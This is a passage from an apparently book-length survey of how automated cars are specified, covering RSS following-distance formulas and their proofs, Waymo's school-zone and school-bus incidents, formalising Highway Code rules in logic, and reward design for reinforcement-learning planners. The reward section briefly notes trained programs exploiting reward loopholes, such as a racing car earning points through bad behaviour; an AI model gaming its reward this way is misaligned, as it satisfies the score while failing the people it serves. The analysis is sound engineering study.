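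The duty to avoid a crash also has a mathematical form. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car assumes that this driver will keep driving the same way and looks for a way to avoid the crash by steering or braking. If there is one that does not violate its duties to anyone else, the car must take it.

Right of way is harder to put into a formula. RSS represents it as a priority between two routes that cross. A car on the priority route may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before the crossing point. The rule that right of way is "given, not taken" means that priority does not excuse a crash. For example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to do so.

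A planner can compute all this once somebody has specified who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority over cars on a typical residential street. On other roads with pavements, they think it is common sense that drivers need not worry about someone on the pavement suddenly running out. Many streets fit both descriptions. The formulas also have no term for two drivers negotiating over who goes first by edging forward or waving each other on.

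The rule about limited visibility depends most on judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that ordinary driving would be impossible if a car were as cautious as possible and assumed that every hidden spot contained a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. A car waiting to pull out beside a building could never do so, because a hidden car further up the road might always be travelling fast enough to hit it.

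They therefore let the car assume that hidden road users behave reasonably, and define "reasonably" with further parameters, such as a maximum speed that depends on the location, the priorities and the layout of the road. The rule doesn't set values for these parameters, so someone still has to decide what a driver may reasonably assume about people out of sight, which is a large part of what a court does when it applies the duty of reasonable care.

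### What the formal proofs cover

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous physical motion. They modelled two cars moving in the same direction along a line. The cars start a safe distance apart, never reverse, and may accelerate or brake freely within their limits as long as the gap is safe. Otherwise, they must make the proper response. They proved that no sequence of permitted choices leads to a collision, for any positive parameter values with b_min smaller than b_max.

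The proof depends on a condition that remains true throughout the drive. If x_r and x_f are the positions of the rear and front cars, it is:

x_r + v_r²/(2·b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2·b_max)

The left side is the point where the rear car would stop if it braked gently from now on, and the right side is the point where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as possible. As long as the first point is never beyond the second, the rear car can stop in time.

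Because the theorem covers every permitted choice, it applies to any planner that keeps to the rules. Strauss and Mitsch used this to derive particular controllers and compile them into Python, with the proof still applying. They deal separately with cars that face each other in one lane. Their following-distance theorem does not cover lane changes, junctions, pedestrians or hidden road users.

A theorem also can't establish that real traffic matches the model. Strauss and Mitsch therefore generate monitors, small programs that check whether the model permits the change from one measured state of the cars to the next. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the monitor reports a mismatch, and the proof no longer applies. This helps an investigator or a test engineer, but the rear car may already be too close by then.

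Hasuo proves a similar result on paper. If the gap satisfies the formula at some moment and the rear car makes the proper response from then on, there will be no collision before it stops. Hasuo also states that a car making the proper response acts responsibly according to the five rules, but says this is not a rigorous theorem because the rules are informal. Three of the rules, those about cutting in, right of way and visibility, do not apply in the single-lane case.

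Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use "utopia" for their promise that no accidents will happen if everyone follows the rules, and they claim it holds even when road users are hidden from one another. Their argument may be sound, but the condition is very hard to meet, because every driver must know the parameters and every pedestrian, including small children, must behave within them. For this reason, Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect zero accidents, but thinks the rules are still useful for deciding who was responsible for a crash.

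### Brakes, slopes, grip and sensors

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, object that the safe distance depends on physical conditions that the car may lack data on, including the front car's braking ability, the slope of the road and the grip of the tyres. Changing one condition at a time in the motorway example shows how much each affects the safe distance.

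| Condition | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| Level, dry road, b_min = 4, b_max = 8 | 83 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Both cars are going down a 6% slope | 100 m |
| The rear car is on snow and can brake at only 2 m/s² | 207 m |

On the slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s². That is a larger share of the rear car's braking, which was weaker to begin with.

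The formula still works if it is given different values for different conditions, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can reply, but the car has to know the conditions before it brakes. The front car may be on cleared tarmac when the rear car is still on snow, or the rear car may reach a patch of ice halfway through its stop. Planning for the worst grip everywhere would mean keeping a distance of 207 metres on a dry summer day. If the makers choose less cautious values, they accept some chance that the assumptions will be false, and the proof's guarantee holds only when the assumptions are true.

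The formula also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is really 28 m/s, the calculated gap is about 7 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing in a separate part of their proposal, which requires that at least two independent systems be able to detect any object. They aim for no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and claim that using independent systems lets engineers confirm that the sensing meets this target with about 100,000 hours of recorded data instead of a billion hours on the road.

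The saving depends heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. If two sensors with independent errors each miss one object in 100,000, both will miss the same object only once in ten billion times. But thick fog can impair both a camera and a lidar, and neither can detect an object hidden behind a van.

### Gaps that are too long for dense traffic

A car that keeps 83 metres from the one in front may be safe but still a nuisance. If all cars were five metres long and kept that distance at 30 m/s, a motorway lane could carry about 1,200 of them an hour, compared with about 1,700 at two-second gaps. In practice, other drivers would move into the space, and each time the automated car would be in a dangerous situation it had not caused and would have to drop back.

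Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would be a serious fault, since they want RSS to permit agile driving. They reject one rule as overcautious because it would keep a car doing 30 m/s 45 metres behind the next one, much farther than ordinary motorway drivers stay. A gap of 83 metres is therefore far too long by their own standard.

Cutting the response time from 0.5 seconds to 0.1 reduces the gap only from 83 metres to 62, which does not solve the problem. To get below 45 metres without changing anything else, the car must guarantee about 5.8 m/s² of braking. A lane could then carry over 2,000 cars an hour, but the proper response would be an unpleasantly hard stop whenever somebody cut in and made the gap too short. Hasuo also notes that proper responses can be harsh. A good planner tries to avoid needing them by leaving extra room where traffic allows.

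### From a formula to a standard

Engineers soon proposed using RSS, or the ideas behind it, in industry standards. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, a standard of the engineering association IEEE. The finished standard, published in 2022, sets out which kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users a safety model has to take into account, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. It does not prescribe a formula or fix the values, so two companies can both follow it and keep very different distances.

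Hasuo also sees a use for RSS in deciding who is liable for a crash. Manufacturers currently don't know how much liability they face for what their cars do, and a rule that a car is not responsible if it followed the RSS principles would make their liability clearer. Courts might not accept such a rule, because a judge who thinks b_max was too low for the road in question could still find that the manufacturer did not take reasonable care.

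### A child running out from a queue of cars

The collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows what the rule about limited visibility permits. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released preliminary findings on 3 March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. It was empty and going north at 17 mph in dry, clear weather.

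Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old pupil got out of the last one by the right rear door and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need an ambulance.

This differs from the account in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which mentions double-parked vehicles but not a queue. The difference affects what a driver should have expected. A double-parked car may be empty, but a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m. is likely to have children in it.

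Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider almost this situation. In one of their examples of limited visibility, a child is hidden behind a parked car, and they allow the automated car to assume that the child will not suddenly run into its path. Once the child becomes visible, the car must respond properly. Waymo describes such a response in a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), saying that its technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard. If that account is accurate, the car would probably not be responsible under RSS with its original assumption.

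Many people would find that verdict hard to accept. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child appearing between vehicles during school drop-off is an ordinary event that a careful driver prepares for. In his view, Waymo's comparison with an attentive human leaves out the caution that the driver should have shown before the child came into view. He adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and that a careful driver might have taken another route.

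Waymo's own figures support Koopman's point about approach speed. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 289 − 36 = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached the girl. This assumes she would have run out the same distance ahead of it, which nobody can know. But 15 mph would not have been unreasonably slow for that street, since the NTSB places the crash about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone, in a stretch where the limit was 25 mph.

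No speed limit could have eliminated the danger. A child running at 3 m/s who emerges one metre to the side of the car's path reaches that path in a third of a second. A car that needs half a second to respond can't start braking in that time, however slowly it is going. A lower speed makes a collision less likely and less harmful, but somebody has to decide how much delay to accept in return.

RSS allows assumptions about hidden road users to vary with place and conditions, so a regulator could make it more cautious by requiring cars near schools to expect running children at certain hours. But the rule would need a boundary, and children just beyond it would be no less likely to run out. Blad reports that after Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked the company to offer no rides during drop-off and pick-up. This simpler remedy would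 change the cars' operating limits instead of their formulas.

The NTSB's March account does not give a probable cause. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave around schools, whether it kept to the posted limits, and what it did after the impact. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Waymo's software fix for school buses. The Straits Times' report that day, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome.

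## Turning traffic law into rules a machine can check

A car can keep a safe distance from everyone and still break the law, for example by driving through a red light at an empty junction. Its specification therefore has to cover the traffic code, which lawmakers wrote for people who could fill in the gaps from experience. *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, by Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, lists typical phrases and the questions an engineer would have to ask about them, such as what speed to reach when told to "slow down", how to define safety in "when it is safe to do so", and what counts as necessary in "only when necessary".

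### Laws for carmakers and laws for drivers

Some laws about cars are precise and others are vague. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, use brakes to explain the difference. A European directive sets out in detail how carmakers must design and build brakes, and an engineer can test whether a particular brake complies. The driver, not the carmaker, is responsible for using the brakes at the right moment. The law requires the driver to drive with due care and attention, which means braking when necessary to prevent a collision and not braking needlessly when that could cause one.

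McLachlan and colleagues call this separation the "semantic normative gap". The technical standards exist so that people can drive lawfully, but a car that meets all of them can still be driven unlawfully. When software does the driving, its makers also have to deal with the rules for drivers, which are vague so that they can fit unforeseen circumstances.

A speed limit is easy to apply to an automated car, but Rule 161 of the British Highway Code, on using all mirrors effectively, may have no purpose for a car whose sensors cover every direction. The driver's duty to make sure that children wear seat belts must pass to someone or something else. McLachlan and colleagues suggest that the car could be prevented from driving until the belts are fastened, or that the law could make an adult passenger responsible.

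The rules in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* vary widely in precision. Drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph, but at higher speeds the guidance is only to give them "more space". Some rules include exceptions. For instance, a driver must stop at an amber light unless the car has already crossed the line or is so close to it that stopping might cause a collision.

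Other rules conflict with each other. A driver who can't leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of space should wait behind, but drivers also shouldn't hold up a long queue of traffic. A driver can't do both on a narrow road with a steady stream of oncoming cars and nowhere to pull in.

Sartor and Wyner explain in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* that "MUST" in traffic rules marks an obligation that may carry a penalty, while "should" usually marks good practice. This advice is mostly not binding by itself, but police and courts may refer to it when deciding who was to blame for an accident. An engineer who programs every "should" as an absolute rule makes the rules stricter than they are.

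### Rule 163, from words to numbers

Under Rule 163, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left "as soon as you can" but should not "cut in". *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for turning such rules into assertions, which are statements that a program can check against recorded driving. The method rewrites one clause at a time as a yes-or-no question and translates the question into logic. A person then compares the logic with the original text. A single rule may need five to ten assertions.

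The first step is to decide which clauses to include. Rule 163 also tells drivers not to assume they can simply follow another vehicle that is overtaking. A camera can record that a car followed, but not what its driver assumed, so Harper and colleagues leave out clauses like this.

Checking the clause about moving back means determining whether the car returned promptly and left enough room. The next table gives one possible set of measurable criteria to replace the clause's wording.

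| Wording | Measurable stand-in | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Move back to the left" | Part of the car crosses into the left lane | Whether the move starts with the indicator, the first wheel over the line, or the whole car |
| "Cut in" | The gap behind the car is shorter than the other car covers in two seconds | How long the gap must be, and whether to measure it in seconds or metres |
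| No wording | The gap must stay long enough for three seconds | How long the duty lasts |
| "As soon as you can" | The whole car is in the left lane within five seconds of the gap becoming long enough | How much delay to allow, and what excuses a longer one |

The two-second figure comes from Rule 168, which advises a driver to drop back to a two-second gap when somebody overtakes and pulls in ahead. That makes the number defensible but not conclusively right, because the rule is addressed to the driver who has been overtaken, and it would be unnecessary if everyone who overtook left two seconds.

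The next step is to write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. G means "always" and F means "eventually", and numbers in square brackets limit them to a period in seconds. Let g be the gap in metres between the back of the automated car and the front of the car it has passed, and let v be the other car's speed in metres per second. The two parts of the clause become:

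G( return → G[0,3] ( g ≥ 2·v ) )

G( room → F[0,5] back )

"Return" is true at the moment the car starts to cross into the left lane, "room" at the moment the gap first reaches two seconds, and "back" whenever the whole car is in the left lane. The first formula requires the gap to be at least two seconds from the moment of return until three seconds later. The second requires the car to be back in the left lane within five seconds of having room.

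A yes-or-no check treats a gap that is ten centimetres too short the same as one that is thirty metres too short. Engineers therefore also calculate a margin, often called "robustness", which measures by how much the car kept or broke the rule. For the condition g ≥ 2·v, the margin is g − 2·v. If the condition must "always" hold, the overall margin is the smallest one in the period, because one bad moment is enough to break the rule. If it must "eventually" hold, the overall margin is the largest. The car kept the rule if the result is positive and broke it if the result is negative.

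The first formula has a margin in metres, but a natural margin for the second formula is the number of seconds left before the deadline. To combine the two margins into one score, somebody has to decide how many metres should count as much as one second.

### Testing the rule on a short drive

Suppose an automated car on a dual carriageway is doing 25 m/s (56 mph) and overtakes a car doing a steady 20 m/s (45 mph). Once the back of the automated car draws level with the front of the other car, the gap between them grows by 5 metres every second. The required gap is 40 metres. The automated car starts to move back six seconds after drawing level.

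| Time | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s (starts to return) | 30 m | −10 m |
| 7 s | 35 m | −5 m |
| 8 s | 40 m | 0 m |
| 9 s | 45 m | +5 m |

The smallest margin is −10 metres, so under the formula the car has cut in. Many drivers would disagree, since the gap was one and a half seconds and growing. Other reasonable definitions of "cut in" lead to different results for the same 30-metre gap.

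| Shortest gap that is not cutting in | Length | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 20 m | +10 m |
| The RSS following distance, with 4 and 8 m/s² of braking | 29 m | +1 m |
| Two seconds | 40 m | −10 m |
| The overtaken car's full stopping distance | 43 m | −13 m |

The last figure comes from a formula that Harper and colleagues fitted to the Highway Code's table of stopping distances. They chose the full stopping distance for a neighbouring clause about not getting too close before overtaking, and noted that the rule doesn't specify a distance.

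The three-second period also affects the result. Suppose the car waits until nine seconds to move back, when the gap is 45 metres, and then brakes at 5 m/s² for three seconds because of a queue ahead. The gap shrinks to 37.5 metres, which is 2.5 metres too short, so the car fails. It would have passed if the formula covered only the moment of return, although pulling in front of somebody and braking is a typical way of cutting in.

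But with the longer period, the car can fail the check because of what another driver does. If the automated car keeps its speed and the overtaken driver accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, the gap after three seconds is 51 metres and the required gap has risen to 52, so the car fails by a metre. The engineers could fix this by using the other car's speed at the moment of return, though the Highway Code doesn't specify that either.

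On a road with one lane in each direction, waiting for the full two-second gap would keep the car on the wrong side for another two seconds and 50 metres. If a vehicle were coming the other way, a driver might be right to accept the margin of −10 metres.

### What an outside examiner can't see

Harper and colleagues tested a related clause in Rule 162, which requires drivers to make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. They simulated an automated car passing a parked vehicle on a straight road in Bristol at 25 mph, with another car approaching at the same speed. The automated car followed the same path in all three runs, and only the distance to the oncoming car changed.

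The distance a car needs to overtake depends on its driving style. A relaxed driver pulls out early and returns gently, so needs more road than an aggressive one. The examiner may not know which style the software was using, so Harper and colleagues compared each run with the distance required for each of three styles.

| What happened | Distance ahead | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
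| The cars passed safely | 76 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The cars came within a metre of each other | 58 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The cars collided head-on | 36 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The car's actual path was close to the nominal style, and the verdicts in that column are sensible. A safe manoeuvre fails if the examiner assumes the relaxed style, and a near miss passes if the examiner assumes the aggressive one, for which 40 metres is enough. The logic is the same each time, so the errors come from a wrong assumption about the car's intended driving style.

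A second experiment used video from a human driver who had to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre. About six seconds into the manoeuvre, an oncoming car appeared from behind a dip and a slight bend, and the checks changed from pass to fail. They then briefly changed back to pass because light rain and the small image of the distant car caused errors in the vehicle-detection program.

### Other ways to write the rules down

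Researchers have applied temporal logic and similar languages to whole groups of rules. Irvine and colleagues list several such projects, including Rizaldi and Althoff's 2015 work on rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and Maierhofer and colleagues' formal versions of motorway rules in 2020 and junction rules in 2022. Rizaldi and Althoff wanted to settle who was accountable after an accident, and a language that leaves nothing to interpretation suits that purpose. But these projects need a digital model of every lane and marking, and the researchers have to make assumptions that a lawyer may not share about what visibility, distance and safety mean.

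But few lawyers can read temporal logic, so Irvine and colleagues propose a structured form of English built from phrases such as IF, MUST and UNLESS, which software could later convert into symbols. Police officers, lawyers and engineers could all check the same text. The format still allows vague terms. An author may write that the distance to a junction is "sufficient" or that it is greater than 10 metres, but software can check only the second as it stands. Their version of Rule 162 still contains the word "suitable", and it changes "should" to "MUST".

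Even a careful translation can easily change a rule, as happened with the one on fog lights. The original forbids drivers to use fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. The structured version requires drivers to switch them on if there is fog and visibility is seriously reduced, which turns a permission into an obligation. It also bans them only when there is fog, so drivers may use them on a clear night.

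Language models can draft translations like this in seconds, but their drafts need the same scrutiny. Both versions of the fog-light rule are fluent, so a reviewer who looks only for nonsense will miss the difference. It is safer to test the original and the translation on invented situations, such as a clear night with the fog lights on, and check whether they lead to the same result.

Rules with exceptions need a different kind of logic. In ordinary logic, "nobody may cross the line" contradicts "this car may cross the line". Defeasible deontic logic avoids the contradiction. It is "deontic" because it deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" because a stronger rule can override a conclusion that would otherwise stand.

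British law already solves much of the problem of the double-parked van. The Highway Code prohibits overtaking that involves crossing double white lines when the nearer line is solid, but Rule 129 lets a driver cross, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle. In defeasible logic, the general rule is that the car must not cross a solid line, the exception is that it may cross to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear, and a third statement gives the exception priority. If the van drives off, the exception no longer applies and the prohibition returns. Somebody still has to define "clear" for a road that the van partly hides.

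Most useful exceptions to traffic rules have never been written down. Sartor and Wyner write rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that converts into the programming language Prolog. They accept that nobody can list every abnormal situation, so they include a general term for "abnormal", which a listed exception or the car's own justification at the time can satisfy. If a speed camera or similar device detects a violation, a separate program called the validator examines the justification and decides whether to impose a penalty, much as a police officer or judge would. This moves the judgement from the rule's author to the validator. The approach also requires the car to perceive the situation correctly, which Sartor and Wyner assume.

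### When a car may break the law

Gerdes and Thornton's distinction between constraints and costs also applies to traffic law. A car whose makers treat the law as a constraint obeys it however long the delay. If they treat it as a cost instead, the car breaks the law whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty, so whoever sets the penalty decides how often that happens.

Some engineers prefer "exceptional driving principles", under which the car may break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. The car could swerve across a solid line to miss a child, but it couldn't move past a red light to let an ambulance through, which Sartor and Wyner say human drivers readily understand. It would also have to stay behind a double-parked van in a place without an exception like Rule 129, because it can wait there without hitting anything.

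Speeding with the surrounding traffic is a harder case. In Sartor and Wyner's system, a car can treat speeding as an option if the vehicles around it are going at a similar speed. Each car starts with a number of points, loses some for every confirmed violation, and becomes less likely to break rules as its points run out. This resembles how many people drive, but it makes obeying the law one consideration to weigh against others, and it gives a car with a clean record the most freedom to speed.

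The argument for matching the speed of traffic is that a slow car forces others to brake and overtake. But a car doing 70 mph where the limit is 60 needs 36% more distance to brake than it would at the limit. The argument also depends on having human drivers to follow. If most cars on a road were automated and each matched the others, the speed limit would have little effect on any of them.

Tesla wrote an unlawful exception into its "Full Self-Driving" test software, which required a human driver to supervise. The software let cars roll slowly through some all-way stop junctions if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many people drive like this, but the law requires a full stop. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update. The rule was precise and the cars followed it correctly, so better logic or sensors would not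 have made them lawful.

After the recall, 58 incident reports prompted an NHTSA investigation into how Tesla's software drives, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

A police officer may let a human driver roll through a stop sign. Officials are much less likely to tolerate a company that programs its cars to do the same, because that choice applies to every car at every junction that meets the conditions, and it leaves a written record.

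### Passing stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The rule is about as clear as traffic law gets, and the lights and arm show drivers when it applies, but Waymo's robotaxis broke it many times.

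On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

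A car can break a clear rule because its software encodes the rule wrongly or fails to detect that it applies. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves both kinds of error. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

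The car had detected the bus and was already yielding to it. The main error was that the software could rank keeping out of the way above staying still. This ordering had been in place for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars began to infer wrongly that they were obstructing somebody, so the order of the two duties now affected how they drove. A mistake in a specification can therefore stay hidden until engineers change a different part of the software.

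Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December.

This explanation may have been incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city since May. The fault described in the recall can't have caused any that happened before the August software was in use. In Austin, Texas, the school district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. According to BGR, the district counted at least five violations after Waymo's update had supposedly solved the problem.

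Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had suspended its service at drop-off and pick-up times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. A district spokesman told CBS News that the company had refused the request and that its cars had received their 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. Waymo responded to criticism by saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it covers crashes on all kinds of trips and doesn't show that the cars stop for school buses.

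### The remote assistant who answered "No"

A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction, flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

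The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service whose staff advise the software from a distance. Another car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. One more car followed it, and there was no crash.

Here the software seems to have had the right rule, since the car stopped and asked exactly the question the rule depended on. The failure occurred because a person made a recognition error, which neither more precise wording of the law nor the fix to the order of duties could have prevented.

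The makers' specification still contributed, because it allowed one person's "No" to send the car past a bus it had already stopped for. A wrong "No" may send the car towards a child, while a wrong "Yes" keeps an empty car waiting for a minute or so. Waymo could require a second opinion before the car moves, or have the car wait until its cameras show that the bus's arms have folded away.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, so a robotaxi that copied local habits would have broken the law sooner. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Comparing robotaxis with that rate helps to measure the added danger, but the law doesn't excuse a driver because others did the same.

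In January, the NTSB began investigating the school-bus incidents, as School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reported. The article also mentions a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and began the previous Friday, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and the agency wants to find out what caused them. The causes may include further conflicts between duties, signals the cars didn't detect, and wrong answers from remote assistants, each of which would need a different remedy.

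Waymo said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a citation requires someone to record and report the violation, as the cameras on Austin's buses allow, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

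## Scoring comfort and progress, by hand or from human judgements

A car that stayed parked could keep a safe distance from everyone and obey every traffic law, so its makers also have to specify that it should make progress and keep its passengers comfortable. Comfort and progress both come in degrees, so engineers usually score each and add the scores.

### Measuring a comfortable ride

The simplest measures of comfort come from the car's motion. Passengers feel acceleration as a steady push, whether the car is speeding up, braking or turning. They feel jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as a jolt. If a car takes one second to build up to 3 m/s² of braking, the jerk is 3 m/s³. If it takes a tenth of a second, the jerk is 30 m/s³ and passengers' heads snap forward.

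An engineer can set a limit on each quantity and check every planned movement against it. Under the rules of NAVSIM, a public benchmark for planners, a plan fails on comfort if its jerk exceeds 8.37 m/s³ at any moment, according to *iPad* (2025), a paper on a learned planner. The benchmark covers only the next four seconds, so it can't detect motion sickness, which builds up over many minutes of gentle swaying, braking and speeding up.

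A ride can stay well inside such limits and still frighten people. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who has seen the need to slow down but brakes later than the passenger would like, so for a moment the passenger can't tell whether the driver has noticed.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stationary queue, and takes one second to reach its full braking. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs about 110 metres to stop. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 60 metres, so it can start braking 50 metres later. The harder braking starts with a jerk of 4 m/s³, less than half the benchmark's limit. But the passenger has spent another two and a half seconds heading for the queue at 20 m/s, with no sign that the car has detected it.

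To capture that fear, a score would need a term for how close the car comes to hazards and how fast it is going at the time. That might not be enough, because people also react to the personality they see in the car. The University of Michigan School of Information reports a study in which riders rated the car's safety 8.9% to 13.8% higher if they believed it was agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable. Some riders may have seen those traits in the car because its driving already felt safe.

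Makers could ask passengers to rate each trip. Knox and colleagues point out that such ratings are biased and that constant surveys would annoy people, and wonder whether observing who uses the service again would be better. That measure is also flawed, since people may come back because the rides are cheap.

### What a crash is worth in kilometres

Many experimental planners use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. The reward function, which scores the program's driving, amounts to a cost function with the sign reversed. Most designers define it as a sum of separate terms for progress, crashes, comfort and so on.

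Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres earns 100 points and loses 100, so on average it scores zero, the same as a parked car. Any car that crashes less often scores better than a parked one. In general, the break-even distance between crashes is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre.

Human drivers crash far less often than once per 100 kilometres. The ratios that Knox and colleagues give for American drivers imply roughly 75,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes for sober 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group with the worst record, and about 2,000 for drunk ones. A penalty of 100 points therefore makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes about 750 times as often as a sober teenager. The designers would have to raise the penalty to about 75,000 points to hold the car to the sober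 teenager's crash rate.

The crash penalty also affects how a good car drives, because it determines how much risk is worth taking for a given gain. In an hour, a car doing 60 km/h covers 10 kilometres more than one doing 50, which earns it 10 more points. With a penalty of 100, those points offset a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of crashing during that hour. The penalty also determines how much discomfort is worth accepting for safety. If the penalty is 100 and each episode of hard braking loses one point, the car should brake hard only when this reduces the chance of a crash by more than one percentage point. With a penalty of 75,000, any reduction greater than one in 75,000 would be enough.

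Designers have a practical reason for keeping the crash penalty low. A program crashes constantly early in training, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn that staying still scores best and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a program that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves.

### Nineteen rewards for learning to drive

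Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, often with help from the people who wrote them. They developed eight checks for reward functions, and a designer can apply most of these checks before training. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding or example |
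|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for habits thought to help, instead of for outcomes | 13 of the 19 papers |
| Order of preference | People agree which of two trips is better, and the scores disagree | 7 of the 9 rewards tested |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than staying parked at a crash rate people would reject | Both of the other 2 |
| Learnable loopholes | The trained program earns points through bad behaviour | A racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
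| Missing attributes | No term for something that matters | With no term for passengers, violent braking costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A crash penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the driving looks right | All 8 papers whose authors described their method |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as when a trip ends | 9 of the 10 papers examined closely |

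"Reward shaping" means adding points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, so that the program can learn before it first reaches a destination. The 13 papers rewarded behaviour such as staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight and overtaking, or penalized behaviour such as changing lanes. Each of these rewards and penalties can teach the wrong behaviour in some situations. For example, a car that loses points for changing lanes may learn to stay beside a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

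One of these rewards, from a 2018 system called CIRL, gives an absurd result for the double-parked van. The system lost 100 points for each tenth of a second the car overlapped the oncoming lane, and 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. Spending three seconds in that lane to pass the van would lose 3,000 points, thirty times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, although a crash also ended the trip and any chance to earn more.

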